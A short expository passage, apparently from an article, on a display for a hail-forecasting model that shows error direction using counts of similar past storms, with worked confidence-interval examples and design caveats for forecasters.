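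Unlike a saliency map, this display gives the direction and approximate size of a likely error and points to evidence outside the model. But it depends on having enough similar cases. If 30 of 120 similar storms produced hail, the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 33%. If three of 12 did, it could be from 9% to 53%, a range too wide to justify correcting a score of 40%. Developers could find more cases by defining similarity more loosely, but they might then include storms in which the failure doesn't occur.

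The display should also show the number of similar cases when no known failure mode applies. Otherwise, forecasters may read an empty line as reassurance, when it could mean that the model has rarely encountered such a storm. Developers would have to rerun the model on the archived storms whenever they retrain it.
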